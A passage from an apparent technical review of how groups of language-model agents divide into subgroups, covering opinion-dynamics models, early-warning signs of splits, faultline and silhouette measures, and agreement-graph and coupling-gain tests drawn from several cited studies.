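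Kong and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of 512 agents, each with about eight neighbours and noisy observations. When agents exchanged two-valued messages, their accuracy first improved as ω rose, then collapsed, eventually falling below what they would have achieved by ignoring one another. More detailed messages shrank the range in which the group was stuck. Limited attention also caused lock-in, even when agents shared their full estimates. Agents that listened only to the few strongest messages mostly heard the prevailing view, because those messages tended to agree with it.

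Among language-model agents, minutes that list only votes resemble the two-valued messages, and a summary that keeps only the most forceful statements resembles limited attention. A developer could reduce the risk from both by recording how strongly each agent favoured its choice.

These simulations show a whole group getting stuck on one choice, so they don't directly explain a split. But two subgroups could each get stuck if they discounted each other's votes. Suppose the four speed agents have been voting to launch and the three cautious agents to test, and each agent weights an ally's vote at 0.5 and an opponent's at 0.1, with launch votes counted as positive and test votes as negative. The votes of a speed agent's three allies and three opponents add up to +1.2, so it keeps voting to launch until the evidence falls below −1.2. The votes of a cautious agent's two allies and four opponents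 add up to −0.6, so it keeps voting to test until the evidence rises above +0.6.

Between those points the group stays divided, although all seven agents apply the same rule to the same evidence. This complicates the earlier suggestion to give agents the same evidence and see whether they still split. A disagreement that began over facts could be mistaken for a difference in values unless the agents answer without seeing one another's votes.

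Kong and colleagues also tested a way to free a stuck group. At rare, random times, an agent learned whether its last choice had been right. If it had been wrong, the agent switched from listening to its neighbours to ignoring them, or back again. This let the group follow changes again but slightly lowered its peak accuracy. The agents that kept listening benefited most, because some of their neighbours were now reporting independent judgements.

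This remedy works only when there is a right answer, so it can correct a mistaken belief about a launch but can't resolve a disagreement about how much to value caution.

### Removing the bias may not reunite the group

Flache (2017), in *About renegades and outgroup-haters*, models a split between two subgroups more directly. The simulation has two groups of 50 people whose opinions range from 0 to 1. When two people interact, they move closer together or further apart depending on the discrepancy between them. For people from different groups, the discrepancy in the version with fixed bias is

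d = (1 − β) × opinion gap + β

where β is the weight on group membership. They attract each other if d is below 0.5 and repel each other if it is above 0.5. The strength of either effect is (1 − 2d)², so it is close to zero when d is near 0.5.

The groups started with average opinions of about 0.43 and 0.57. They reached consensus when β was below about 0.4 and moved to opposite ends of the scale when β was higher. Setting d to 0.5 shows why a small increase in bias can have such a large effect. The table converts opinions to the budget scale of 0 to 100.

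| Weight on group membership | Gap above which the subgroups repel each other |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 37.5 |
| 0.3 | 28.6 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 | 0 |

The simulated groups started about 14.5 points apart, just within the limit for a weight of 0.4. The budget group's requests of 20 and 80 are 60 points apart, so under these rules the subgroups would repel each other even without any group bias.

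Now suppose the two subgroups start at 45 and 55. A weight of 0.5 drives them apart until they reach 0 and 100. If a developer then removes the bias completely, the limit returns to 50 points, but the subgroups are 100 points apart and continue to repel each other. Removing the bias at the start would have prevented the split, but now the developer would also have to bring the subgroups within 50 points of each other, perhaps by resetting their memories.

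This example depends on agents repelling each other. If distant agents ignored each other instead, the subgroups would stop moving apart once they lost contact. In Dhayalkar's experiments, some small language models moved away from another agent's opinion, but the experiments do not establish that this repulsion grows stronger as opinions grow further apart.

### Two subgroups joined by a weak link

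*Stabilizing Role of Uninformed Participants in Collective Decision Making* (Colombo, Eyrea Irazú and colleagues, 2026) examines two tightly connected modules of agents with few links between them. Each agent's opinion is a direction, like the heading of a bird in a flock. Each module's leaders prefer a particular direction, and agents turn towards their neighbours. The angle between the two preferred directions measures the conflict. The pull between two linked agents is strongest when their opinions are 90° apart, so the few links between modules can exert only a limited pull.

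According to one theorem, the modules have a stable polarized state if the coupling between them is below some threshold. In this state, agents in each module stay close to their own leaders' preferred direction. The theorem doesn't give a value for the threshold, which can depend on the conflict angle.

That doesn't yet make the split hard to reverse. In the paper's simplified equations, each module moves as a unit, and the pull of its leaders balances the pull of the links. If the two sets of leaders are equally strong and prefer directions 90° apart, the steady gap between the modules is as follows.

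| Strength of the links relative to one module's leaders | Gap between the modules |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 79° |
| 0.5 | 47° |
| 1 | 30° |
| 2 | 17° |

The gap shrinks smoothly as the links get stronger, with no tipping point. In this example, a developer who weakened the links and then restored them would get the original compromise back.

Hysteresis requires a sudden break, which has been proved only conditionally. A second theorem describes how the compromise state disappears as conflict rises, but it assumes that the simplified equations have such a break at an angle below 180°. For two equally strong modules, the equations have no break in that range. The evidence for a sudden, hard-to-reverse split therefore comes from the simulations.

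| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| Compromise is stable if the leaders disagree only slightly | Proof |
| A polarized state is stable if the coupling is weak enough | Proof, without a figure for the threshold |
| Compromise breaks suddenly as conflict rises | Proof that assumes a break in the simplified equations, plus simulation |
| Lowering the conflict again does not immediately restore compromise | Simulation |

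In the simulations, either compromise or polarization could persist over a range of conflict levels, depending on which came first. The links between agents were fixed, but real agents might stop contacting colleagues they distrust.

The uninformed participants in the title are agents that prefer neither direction and resist rapid turning. They don't change the level of conflict at which compromise breaks, but they delay the visible split. Just past that level, the time a group stays near its old compromise is proportional to the damping of the movement that pulls the modules apart. If conflict rises steadily, doubling the damping lets conflict go 59% further past the breaking point before the split appears.

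If language-model agents behaved similarly, adding neutral members to the budget group could allow more time to reduce the conflict. It could also make the group look united after the basis for its compromise no longer existed.

### Members who share something with both sides

In these models, a group that divides is unlikely to recover by itself. But in 2013, Mäs, Flache, Takács and Jehn simulated teams with faultlines and found that a team can divide and later reunite if some members share traits with both sides.

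A simple averaging example shows why a split could take a long time to close. Suppose three agents want 20, three want 80, and a seventh shares a trait with each side and wants 50. The two sides ignore each other, but every week each of their members moves 5% of the way towards the seventh agent. The gap between the sides falls from 60 points to 36 after ten weeks and to about 5 after fifty. Someone who stopped watching after ten weeks could easily conclude that the split was permanent.

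The outcome changes if contact with the other side also pushes each agent away. If that push is 3% of the gap between them, the gap grows by 1% a week, and a bridging member can slow the division but not reverse it. In the budget group's crosscutting arrangement, more agents share a trait with the other side, which would strengthen the pull towards the middle.

Flache considers another way of avoiding a split, which is to let influence change people's attitudes towards the two groups. Polarization can then become less likely than under fixed bias. A minority that prefers the other group can prevent mutual hostility, and can even lead most people to prefer the group they don't belong to. A speed agent that regularly credits the cautious agents' work might have a similar effect on its allies. That would fit Chen's finding that agents copied generosity towards the other group when their own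 group practised it.

### Slower recovery as a warning sign

Near a tipping point, the forces that hold a group together weaken, so the group recovers more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call *critical slowing down*. In Flache's equation, one conversation between two agents from different subgroups narrows a 10-point gap to 3.6 points if subgroup membership has no weight, but only to 9.94 if its weight is 0.4. Two groups with the same gap may therefore look equally harmonious even though one has almost lost its ability to close it.

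Suppose the gap between two subgroups is normally 10 points and random events disturb it every week. Let φ be the share of each deviation that remains a week later. If one of these events widens the gap by 10 points, 1.25 of those points remain after three weeks when φ is 0.5, and 7.3 remain when φ is 0.9.

Slower recovery also makes the gap more variable, because new disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. If the weekly disturbances have a variance of σ², the variance of the gap, V, must satisfy V = φ²V + σ², which gives

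V = σ² / (1 − φ²)

As φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.33σ² to 5.26σ². The correlation between one week's deviation and the next also rises, because it equals φ. A developer could watch for either change without knowing which mechanism holds the group together.

The developer needs to know which agents belong to each subgroup and track the gap between the subgroups, because the average for the whole group might not show a widening split. For example, if two subgroups are the same size and one moves from 45 to 20 while the other moves from 55 to 80, the gap grows from 10 to 60 but the average stays at 50.

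A slower recovery doesn't necessarily mean that a tipping point is near. The earlier Friedkin–Johnsen example with eight agents has no tipping point, but its recovery still slows when agents give more weight to their own subgroup. As that weight rises from 75% to 95%, the share of a disturbance to the gap that remains after each round rises from 40% to 72%, and the gap's variance rises from 1.19σ² to 2.08σ². These changes show that the two sides listen to each other less, which is useful to know but isn't evidence of an imminent, irreversible split.

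The signal can also come too late. Colombo and colleagues analysed existing data from ten runs in which 100 small robots chose between two identical sites. How strongly the robots leaned towards one site varied most between runs at about step 305. By about step 300, the median run had already reached a clear majority, with at least three robots signalling one site for each robot signalling the other. The peak in variance therefore coincided with the decision and gave no advance warning of it. The researchers consider the data consistent with their model but not decisive support for it.

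### Measuring the distance to a tipping point

Researchers can try to locate the tipping point instead of waiting for recovery to slow. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang and colleagues did this for the collapse of their simulated factory community. They plotted the average change in population against current population size and fitted a curve. The population tends neither to grow nor to shrink where the curve crosses zero.

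The curve has two such points. The community tends to return to the higher one after small losses or gains. The lower one is the tipping point, below which the population tends to keep falling. The distance between them estimates how many agents a stable community can lose before it heads for collapse.

| Instruction to agents | Distance to tipping, in agents |
|---|---|
| None | 19.0 |
| Disregard benevolence | 5.4 |
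| Disregard power | 11.2 |
| Disregard tradition | 21.4 |

Disregarding power made the community more fragile, which would be hard to guess from the value's name. The results are about a population's survival, not its division into subgroups. Zhang and colleagues describe their approach as an empirical diagnostic rather than a mathematical proof, and warn that the thresholds depend on the model behind the agents.

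The same method could work for a split, with the gap between subgroups in place of the population. A developer would plot how much the gap usually changes in a week against its current size, and look for the size at which it starts to grow. Under Flache's fixed-bias equation, two subgroups that are 10 points apart are 18.6 points short of that size when group membership has a weight of 0.3, but only 6.7 points short when it has a weight of 0.4.

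To find the point where a split becomes hard to reverse, the developer has to observe some groups in which the gap between subgroups is growing. Deliberately pushing a group in active use that far would be reckless. The developer could instead test copies of the group that start with different gaps, but the results would apply to the original only if the copies had the same models, instructions and memories.

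### Short records, sudden changes and selected cases

Most groups will have too few meetings for slower recovery to show up clearly in their variance. The figures of 1.33σ² and 5.26σ² assume an unlimited record of meetings. A developer with ten meetings would measure deviations from the average of those ten. When deviations last a long time, they shift that average too, so the expected variance is much lower.

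| Meetings in the record | Expected variance when φ is 0.5 | Expected variance when φ is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.10σ² | 1.59σ² |
| 100 | 1.31σ² | 4.40σ² |
| Unlimited | 1.33σ² | 5.26σ² |

With ten meetings, the expected variance rises by less than half, and random variation could easily mask or produce a rise that small. With 100 meetings, it more than triples, but a group that meets weekly would need almost two years to reach that number, and φ would have to stay constant throughout.

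Because the agents are software, a developer can learn more by testing them than by waiting. The developer could make 100 copies of the group, give one agent in each copy a misleading accident report, correct it at the next meeting, and record how quickly the gap returns to normal. Repeating this every month would show whether recovery was slowing. If the agents' memories start empty every week, the test should measure recovery across the rounds of a single meeting, because no deviation can carry over to the next meeting.

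Even a long record gives no warning of a sudden change. Suppose a developer replaces the model behind the agents, and the weight the agents put on group membership jumps from 0.2 to 0.5. In Flache's model, the gap at which the subgroups repel each other then falls from 37.5 points to 0. This danger didn't exist during earlier meetings, so the developer would have to test copies of the agents with the new model before installing it.

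A signal may also look more reliable than it is because of how researchers choose their cases. In 2012, Boettiger and Hastings described this selection error in research on early warnings. If researchers study only systems that went through a sudden transition, they will include some that were stable but crossed the tipping point by chance. Such a crossing often takes a run of disturbances in the same direction, which can look like slowing recovery.

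Suppose 1,000 budget groups are equally stable and 50 of them split by chance. The warning sign appears beforehand in 30 of those 50 and at some point in 190 of the other 950. A researcher who examined only the groups that split would report that the warning sign preceded 60% of splits. But a developer who acted on every warning would be right in only 30 of 220 cases, or about 14%, though this is higher than the 5% rate of splits among all the groups.

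## Detecting subgroups from agents' values and interaction records

A developer can monitor the gap between two subgroups for critical slowing down only if they know which agents belong to each. In the budget group, the developer can tell from the prompts they wrote. But subgroups can also come from the models behind the agents, the users they serve or the contents of their memories, and then nobody has written the division down. A developer can look for it by measuring the agents' values before they interact, studying the record of their votes and messages, or changing the messages one agent receives and measuring its response.

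### Faultline strength

Thatcher, Jehn and Zanutto (2003), in *Cracks in Diversity Research*, turned Lau and Murnighan's idea of a faultline into a number. Their measure takes every way of dividing a group in two and calculates what share of all the differences in the group lies between the two sides. The faultline strength, F, is the highest share that any split reaches:

F = max [ Σⱼ Σₖ nₖ (mⱼₖ − mⱼ)² / Σⱼ Σᵢ (xᵢⱼ − mⱼ)² ]

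Here xᵢⱼ is agent i's score on value j, mⱼ is the group's mean on value j, mⱼₖ is subgroup k's mean on value j, and nₖ is the number of agents in subgroup k.

Two groups of four agents, each scored 0 or 1 on speed and on low cost, show what the formula captures.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Faultline strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differences line up | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1.0 |
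| Differences cross | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.5 |

Both groups divide equally on each value, so the denominator is 2 for both. In the first group, separating agents 1 and 2 from agents 3 and 4 accounts for all the differences, which gives 1. In the second, the same split accounts for all the differences on speed but none on cost, which gives 1/2. Splitting the second group by cost also gives 1/2, pairing agent 1 with agent 4 gives 0, and separating any one agent from the other three gives 1/3.

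The same calculation gives 1.0 for the seven budget agents when their views on speed and cost line up, and 0.51 for the crosscutting arrangement described at the start. A computer can instantly check all 63 ways to split seven agents into two groups, but the number of possible splits rises to almost 17 million with twenty-five agents.

Any group whose agents differ at all scores above 0, so a score of 0.5 indicates a weaker split than it may seem to. Averaged over all splits of a given size, the share explained is exactly 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of agents, so the best split must explain at least that much. The minimum is 0.33 for four agents and 0.17 for seven. Seven agents score 0.17 when their profiles are all equally far apart. Scores for groups of different sizes are comparable only after adjusting for this minimum.

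A high score doesn't guarantee a gap, either. The spread group from the earlier budget example, with requests evenly spaced from 20 to 80, scores 0.75 on that one number, because its best split separates the three lowest requests from the four highest. Cutting any wide range in two explains much of the variation, even if the agents just either side of the cut have similar requests.

Strength also doesn't measure how far apart the subgroups are. If four agents give speed a weight of 0.51 and three give it 0.49, the group scores 1.0, the same as with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The agents with nearly equal weights would still divide over the original launch, where the choice depends on whether speed has a weight above 0.5, but they would agree on most other proposals. Zanutto, Bezrukova and Jehn (2011), in *Revisiting faultline conceptualization*, measure this distance as well as strength. Some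 researchers multiply the two. Glenz, Dilba and Meyer (2023), in the documentation for their faultline software, advise against this because distances already enter the strength score. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids that objection and still distinguishes a wide split from a trivial one.

### More than two subgroups

The formula always divides a group in two. Bahargam and colleagues point out that letting it use more subgroups would not help, because putting every agent in its own subgroup would explain all the differences and always score highest. In 2013, Meyer and Glenz proposed an alternative three-step method that can find several subgroups.

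1. Start with every agent alone and repeatedly merge the two most similar clusters until one is left. Each stage is a candidate grouping.
2. Score every candidate by how well its members fit. For each agent, let a be its average distance from the other members of its own cluster and b its average distance from the nearest other cluster. Its *silhouette* is (b − a) / max(a, b), which runs from −1 to 1, and the group's score is the average over its members.
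3. Move individual agents between clusters as long as this raises the average, then keep the best grouping.

When the differences line up, the four agents again score 1.0, since each is identical to its partner. When the differences crosscut, each agent is 1 unit from its partner and about 1.21 units on average from the other pair, so its silhouette is 0.21/1.21, or 0.17. The silhouette thus separates the two groups more sharply than faultline strength does. It also scores the evenly spread budget group lower, at 0.51 instead of 0.75, but 0.51 is still high for a group without a gap.

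The software's documentation includes a team of six people who form three pairs by age, gender and ethnicity. The silhouette method finds all three pairs and gives a score of 0.81. Faultline strength is similar, at 0.77, but it divides the team into only two groups, one containing a single pair and the other containing the remaining two pairs. A developer whose group might contain separate camps favoring speed, caution and low cost should therefore use the silhouette method, or at least check the two-way split against it.

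### Weights, overlapping values and stated values

Both measures require the developer to decide how much each value counts. In the crosscutting group of four, doubling the scale on which the developer measures speed raises faultline strength from 0.5 to 0.8, although no agent has changed. Bahmani, Semnani–Azad and colleagues (2018), in *Team Faultline Measures*, describe existing measures as highly vulnerable to such subjective weights. The usual software default for people treats ten years of age as equal to a difference in gender, which seems arbitrary to Glenz and colleagues. They recommend dividing each numeric attribute by its standard deviation, but in another of their example teams, this turned two subgroups of three into subgroups of four and two.

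Overlapping attributes cause a different error, in which one difference is counted twice. Glenz and colleagues measured two teams by age and years of service, which usually rise together. The second team seemed to have the stronger faultline, scoring 0.78 against the first team's 0.47. After they corrected for the correlation, the second team's score fell to 0.34 and the first's stayed at 0.47. The same error can happen with Schwartz's ten values, since neighbouring values such as conformity and tradition tend to go together. The correction needs more agents than values, so a group of seven is too small to correct for all ten. Scoring the agents on Schwartz's two broad dimensions would be safer.

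Even an accurate score predicts conflict imperfectly, and a low score does not guarantee little conflict. In a study of 79 human groups, Thatcher and colleagues found more conflict and lower performance in groups with strong faultlines than in those with medium ones, but groups with almost no faultline also did worse than those with medium ones. This curved relationship came from supplementary analyses of data with a limited range, so it needs confirmation.

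The weakest part of detection is usually the profile of each agent's values. A questionnaire records what an agent says about its values, which may not match how it acts. Geng and colleagues found that after debates, Claude 4 Sonnet's choice of tools shifted much more than its stated views. In the AI Council, evaluators with the same security perspective behaved differently when they ran on different models. A developer can reduce the mismatch by building profiles from agents' choices. For example, each agent could choose alone between two plans in each of 20 pairs, which trade speed against caution at different rates. The rate at which it switches from the faster plan to the more cautious one would show how much weight it gives to caution relative to speed. An agent could still choose differently in a meeting than it does alone.

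### The agreement graph

Once agents have met, their record shows which of them actually vote together. Bloc stability doesn't measure this because it tracks only who is in the winning bloc. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) develops a procedure for finding subgroups in such records and uses it to test whether agents divide when they know which model each of them runs on.

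Their groups had 9, 12 or 25 agents from three to five families of openly available models, including Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS. In *Leader Election*, the agents had to give one candidate at least 75% of their votes. In *Exclusion*, they voted each round to remove a colleague, which required about two-thirds of the votes. They won if they reduced the group to a set size in time. No agent gained anything by favouring its own family, and the prompts assigned no personas or private goals.

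The analysis has five steps.

1. Log the choices. In every round, each agent casts a vote and sends it with a short message to two colleagues of its choice. The log records the votes and the recipients.
2. Build the agreement graph, a network in which the link from agent i to agent j shows how often j's next vote matched the one i had sent it. If a cautious budget agent writes to an ally in eight rounds and the ally then votes the same way in six, the link is 0.75. If it writes to a speed agent in four rounds and gets one match, the link is 0.25.
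3. Measure same-label preference by dividing the average link between agents with the same label by the average link between agents with different labels. Shuffling the labels 1,000 times shows how often chance produces a ratio as high.
4. Find communities without using the labels. For this step, the weight of a link is the number of matches in both directions. The Louvain method then looks for sets of agents with more weight between them than their overall activity would lead one to expect.
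5. Compare the communities with the labels. Adjusted mutual information is 1 if the two groupings are identical and averages about 0 if they match no better than chance.

Each setting had 50 runs. The researchers reported factions only if the results passed all four statistical tests after correction for multiple testing, two on the preference ratio and two on the match with the labels. The table gives the range of adjusted mutual information across group sizes.

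| What the agents saw | Grouping compared with the communities | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Actual model families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | Actual model families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled family names | Names shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | Actual model families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

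Factions appeared in all 24 settings with family names, whether true or shuffled, and in none of the 12 without labels. The agents divided mainly by what they had read about one another rather than by the models they ran on. In Exclusion, meaningless colours produced the clearest factions in the study.

The division hurt group performance. With 12 agents, true family names cut the success rate from 99% to 86% in Leader Election and from 82.5% to 50% in Exclusion. Elections also took about 1.4 times as many rounds. In a third task, groups elected a leader to answer a difficult science question for them. Groups of nine submitted the right answer 75.0% of the time with family names and 81.8% without them.

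The researchers checked whether agents might have recognised their own model's writing style. Messages from the same model family were slightly more predictable to each model, even when the labels were false. But how likely an agent was to adopt a colleague's vote followed the labels shown. This fits Chen's finding that group labels alone can produce favouritism, and extends it to groups that must reach a joint decision.

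### Using the graph to find value-based subgroups

Del Giudice and colleagues tested whether the communities matched labels they knew in advance. Hidden values have no such labels, but profiles measured before the agents' first meeting could take their place. A developer would group the agents by profile, find communities in their voting record and measure how closely the two groupings match. A close match would suggest that values divide the group, while clear communities that match the profiles poorly would suggest some other cause.

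The procedure compares a vote with the recipient's vote in the next round, which makes sense only if both votes concern the same question. The budget group discusses different proposals at its weekly meetings, so its agents would need to vote at least twice in each meeting, before and after exchanging messages.

The preference ratio can mislead because it counts a pair that never communicated as a link of zero. If every pair that communicates matches half the time, but agents write to all their allies and only half their opponents, the ratio is 2. Agents may seem to follow their allies more readily when they only write to a larger share of them. Averaging only over pairs that communicated would separate how readily agents follow others from whom they write to.

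A match also doesn't show that the agents influence each other. Two cautious agents that share a leaning will often vote alike even if neither reads the other's messages. This may not matter for finding subgroups, but it matters for deciding what to do about them, because hiding names would do little about a split that comes from shared leanings.

The games also involve an unusual kind of decision. Agents vote on each other, so a faction can form simply by supporting its own candidates or removing outsiders. The same labels might have less effect in a budget vote, where the options don't belong to any agent. But real values would give the agents a reason to divide that these games exclude by design.

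The messages offer a clue that is easier to check. In the 12-agent games with family names, between 32% and 62% of messages mentioned a family name, compared with none in the games without them. In the budget group, a rising number of messages about "the cautious agents" would be worth investigating, although agents can discuss a division without voting along it.

### Changing what a neighbour says

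Voting records can't show what an agent would have done if its colleague had said something else. Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measures this by changing a neighbour's stated opinion and keeping everything else the same. The *coupling gain* is the slope of the agent's new opinion against the neighbour's. If a cautious agent answers 65 after hearing a speed agent say 20, and 75 after hearing it say 60, the gain is 10/40, or 0.25. If the agent would have drifted down by 5 points anyway, the slope is the same, because the drift affects both answers. In a single before-and-after comparison, that drift would look like influence.

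Yang measured the gain 20 times for each of five models, using opinions on a scale from 0 to 100. The gain ranged from 0.15 to 0.43 and did not depend on how the prompt phrased the question. It was also about the same whether the number came from a colleague or an impersonal source, so it measures how much weight an agent gives to a number it sees, rather than a specifically social effect.

The result did not hold in group discussions. Yang had six agents running on the same model debate in writing, and separately measured how far a group's written arguments moved one agent towards the group's position.

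| Model | Gain from one neighbour's number | Pull of a group's arguments | Final spread of opinions in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 0.28 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 0.01 or less | 59–76 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 3.0 |

The two models that responded least to one neighbour's number were the only ones whose groups converged. A developer who tested each agent with only one neighbour would have predicted the opposite. Opinion-dynamics models such as Friedkin–Johnsen can't easily reproduce this pattern, because they add up the influence of individual neighbours, so an agent that responds to one should also respond to several who agree. Perhaps some agents change their numbers only when they see broad agreement, as Yang suggests, but the negative relationship between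 response to one neighbour and group convergence was not statistically significant across 15 models.

A developer could look for subgroups in the budget group by comparing how much the same arguments sway each agent when they appear under its supposed allies' names and under its opponents' names. If the names made no difference, the agent would not be distinguishing between the sides. If the arguments swayed it much more under allies' names, that would reveal a barrier between subgroups, even if they happened to agree that week. The test should include the minutes and notes that the agents normally see. *BOUNDARY_SYNC* (2026), which followed agents over ten rounds of analysing gender stereotypes at work, suggests that agents influence one another only through what is in the current prompt. If that holds more widely, a test without the notes would miss any distrust recorded in them.

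Yang also tested whether agents move away from opponents, which would widen a split, and found that none of the five models did. In two communities with opposed opinions, ordinary agents closed 45% to 62% of the gap, while agents prompted to show confirmation bias closed none of it. These results are more encouraging than Dhayalkar's, in which some small models moved away from other opinions. But agents with strong assigned values and a record of past disputes might respond differently.

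### When agreement comes from a shared model

Agents that always vote together may do so because they run on the same model, rather than because they share a distinctive value. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave exam questions to groups of up to 30 agents that ran on the same model. On hard multiple-choice questions, the correlation between agents' answers was about 0.97 before they communicated. On maths problems with free-form answers, it was 0.51 at first and 0.78 after the agents revised their answers.

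The researchers convert a correlation, ρ, into the number of independent agents that would carry the same information:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

At a correlation of 0.97, seven agents have an effective size of 1.03 independent agents, rising to 1.7 at a correlation of 0.51. Four agents that prioritize speed and run on the same model might therefore contribute little more than one opinion counted four times. Of the changes Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, only mixing models raised a team's maximum effective size.

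Exam questions have right answers, so agreeing on them isn't the same as sharing values. The main model was also small and fairly old. But the finding shows why an agreement graph needs a comparison. If the four speed agents run on one model and the three cautious ones on another, two communities in the graph could reflect the models, the instructions or both. Del Giudice and colleagues separated two such causes by shuffling the labels while keeping the models fixed. A developer could do the same for values by running two speed agents and two cautious ones on the first model and the other three agents on the second. If the communities still matched the agents' instructions, that would be good evidence of a value-based split.

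The rearrangement has to properly break the overlap between labels and families. In two of Del Giudice and colleagues' settings with nine agents, the communities matched the actual families as well as the false labels. The group sizes of four, three and two had forced all members of one family to receive the same false label.

A united group can mislead in the same way, because its agreement may come from the model. Yang tests for this by starting the same discussion from different average opinions. The final average rises as much as the starting average if the agents average their views, but stays the same if the model's own belief decides the result. On debatable topics such as nuclear power, four models averaged faithfully. On the claim that the Earth is flat, groups of Claude or GPT-5.5 agents ended about 46 points below their starting average. If the budget group settles near 75 whether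 its agents start around 30 or around 60, its agreement is weak evidence of the values in their prompts.

### Decisions that change with the wording

An agent may change sides only because a sentence was rephrased, which can look like leaving its subgroup. In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents discuss 12 policy scenarios for 20 rounds each and recommend one of three options. On a small model that the researchers ran themselves, exact repeats gave identical results, but the committees often changed their recommendation across 20 versions of each scenario that differed only in phrasing or formatting. Agents that judged once, without discussion, were usually less sensitive to these differences, so discussion tended to magnify them.

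In one health scenario, commercial models were unstable even with identical text and the randomness setting at zero. The researchers tracked the distance between repeated runs of the same committee and estimated λ, the exponential rate at which that distance grew per round. At a rate of 0.0947, the distance grows about fivefold between rounds 3 and 20 (e^(17 × 0.0947) ≈ 5).

| Committee | λ | Growth between rounds 3 and 20 |
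|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.0221 | 1.5 times |
| One model, assigned roles | 0.0541 | 2.5 times |
| Five models, no roles | 0.0947 | 5.0 times |
| Five models, assigned roles | 0.0519 | 2.4 times |

The roles included welfare, rights, equity and security, so they resemble assigned values. Adding roles made a committee that ran on one model less stable and a committee of mixed models more stable, so diversity had no consistent effect on stability. Showing agents the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15 slowed the divergence in all four scenarios where Shimao and colleagues tried it. They don't claim to have proved chaos in the mathematical sense.

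The study measured the committee's average preferences, not which agents sided with each other, so the recommendations could have differed even if the subgroups stayed the same. In a group split four to three, one agent that votes inconsistently can reverse the result. Before treating a changed vote as a sign of a new subgroup, a developer should present the same proposal to copies of the group in several wordings and use each agent's most common vote.

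### How many decisions each method needs

If seven agents split into the same groups of four and three on every contested vote, three such votes are enough to reveal the subgroups. Seven agents can divide into four and three in 35 ways, so if the divisions were random, the chance that the second and third votes would both repeat the first would be 1 in 1,225. Unanimous votes don't help identify the subgroups.

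Subgroups are much harder to detect when agents vote inconsistently. If each agent votes against its own side 20% of the time, only 21% of contested votes show the true division exactly. Two allies vote the same way 68% of the time, and two opponents 32%. After ten votes, a pair of opponents still has a 7% chance of having agreed at least as often as a separate pair of allies. With nine pairs of allies and twelve pairs of opponents, several such comparisons would probably be misleading. After thirty votes, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If only one proposal in three sets speed against caution, thirty such votes take ninety weekly meetings.

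In a single group of seven, shuffling the labels produces only 35 different divisions, so a test based on shuffling can't give a p-value below about 3%, however many votes are recorded. Combining results from many copies of the group, as Del Giudice and colleagues did with their 50 runs, makes lower p-values possible.

| Method | Joint decisions needed | Forecast of later disagreement |
|---|---|---|
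| Faultline strength or silhouette | None, but a value profile for every agent | Thatcher and colleagues linked faultline strength to conflict in human groups but did not forecast who would split |
| Agreement graph | 3 contested votes for a clean split, about 30 for the unsteady one above | Del Giudice and colleagues analysed finished games only |
| Gain from one neighbour | None; 20 repetitions per model | Ranked later discussions in the wrong order |
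| Pull of a group's arguments | None; 30 repetitions per model | Identified which models' groups would keep disagreeing |

Yang's last measure comes closest to a forecast on unseen data. It correctly separated the two models whose groups converged from the three whose groups did not, including in tests with ten agents, sparser networks and an uneven starting split. This result is weaker than it may sound, because picking two of the five models at random would be right one time in ten. Stronger evidence comes from a comparison of 16 models, in which a greater pull went with a smaller final spread (correlation −0.70), although one model's group kept disagreeing despite a strong pull.

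This forecast concerns whether disagreement will last, not which agents will end up on each side or whether values will divide them. To test directly whether values predict the subgroups, a developer could measure the seven agents' profiles and write down the predicted subgroups before running thirty decisions and finding the communities in the record. Ten differently composed groups would be enough for a first result. A developer who knew only that each group would split four to three, and guessed which agents would be on each side, would get at least three of the ten groups exactly right about 0.2% of the time. Predictions from the profiles should also be more accurate than the simpler prediction that agents on the same model will vote together.
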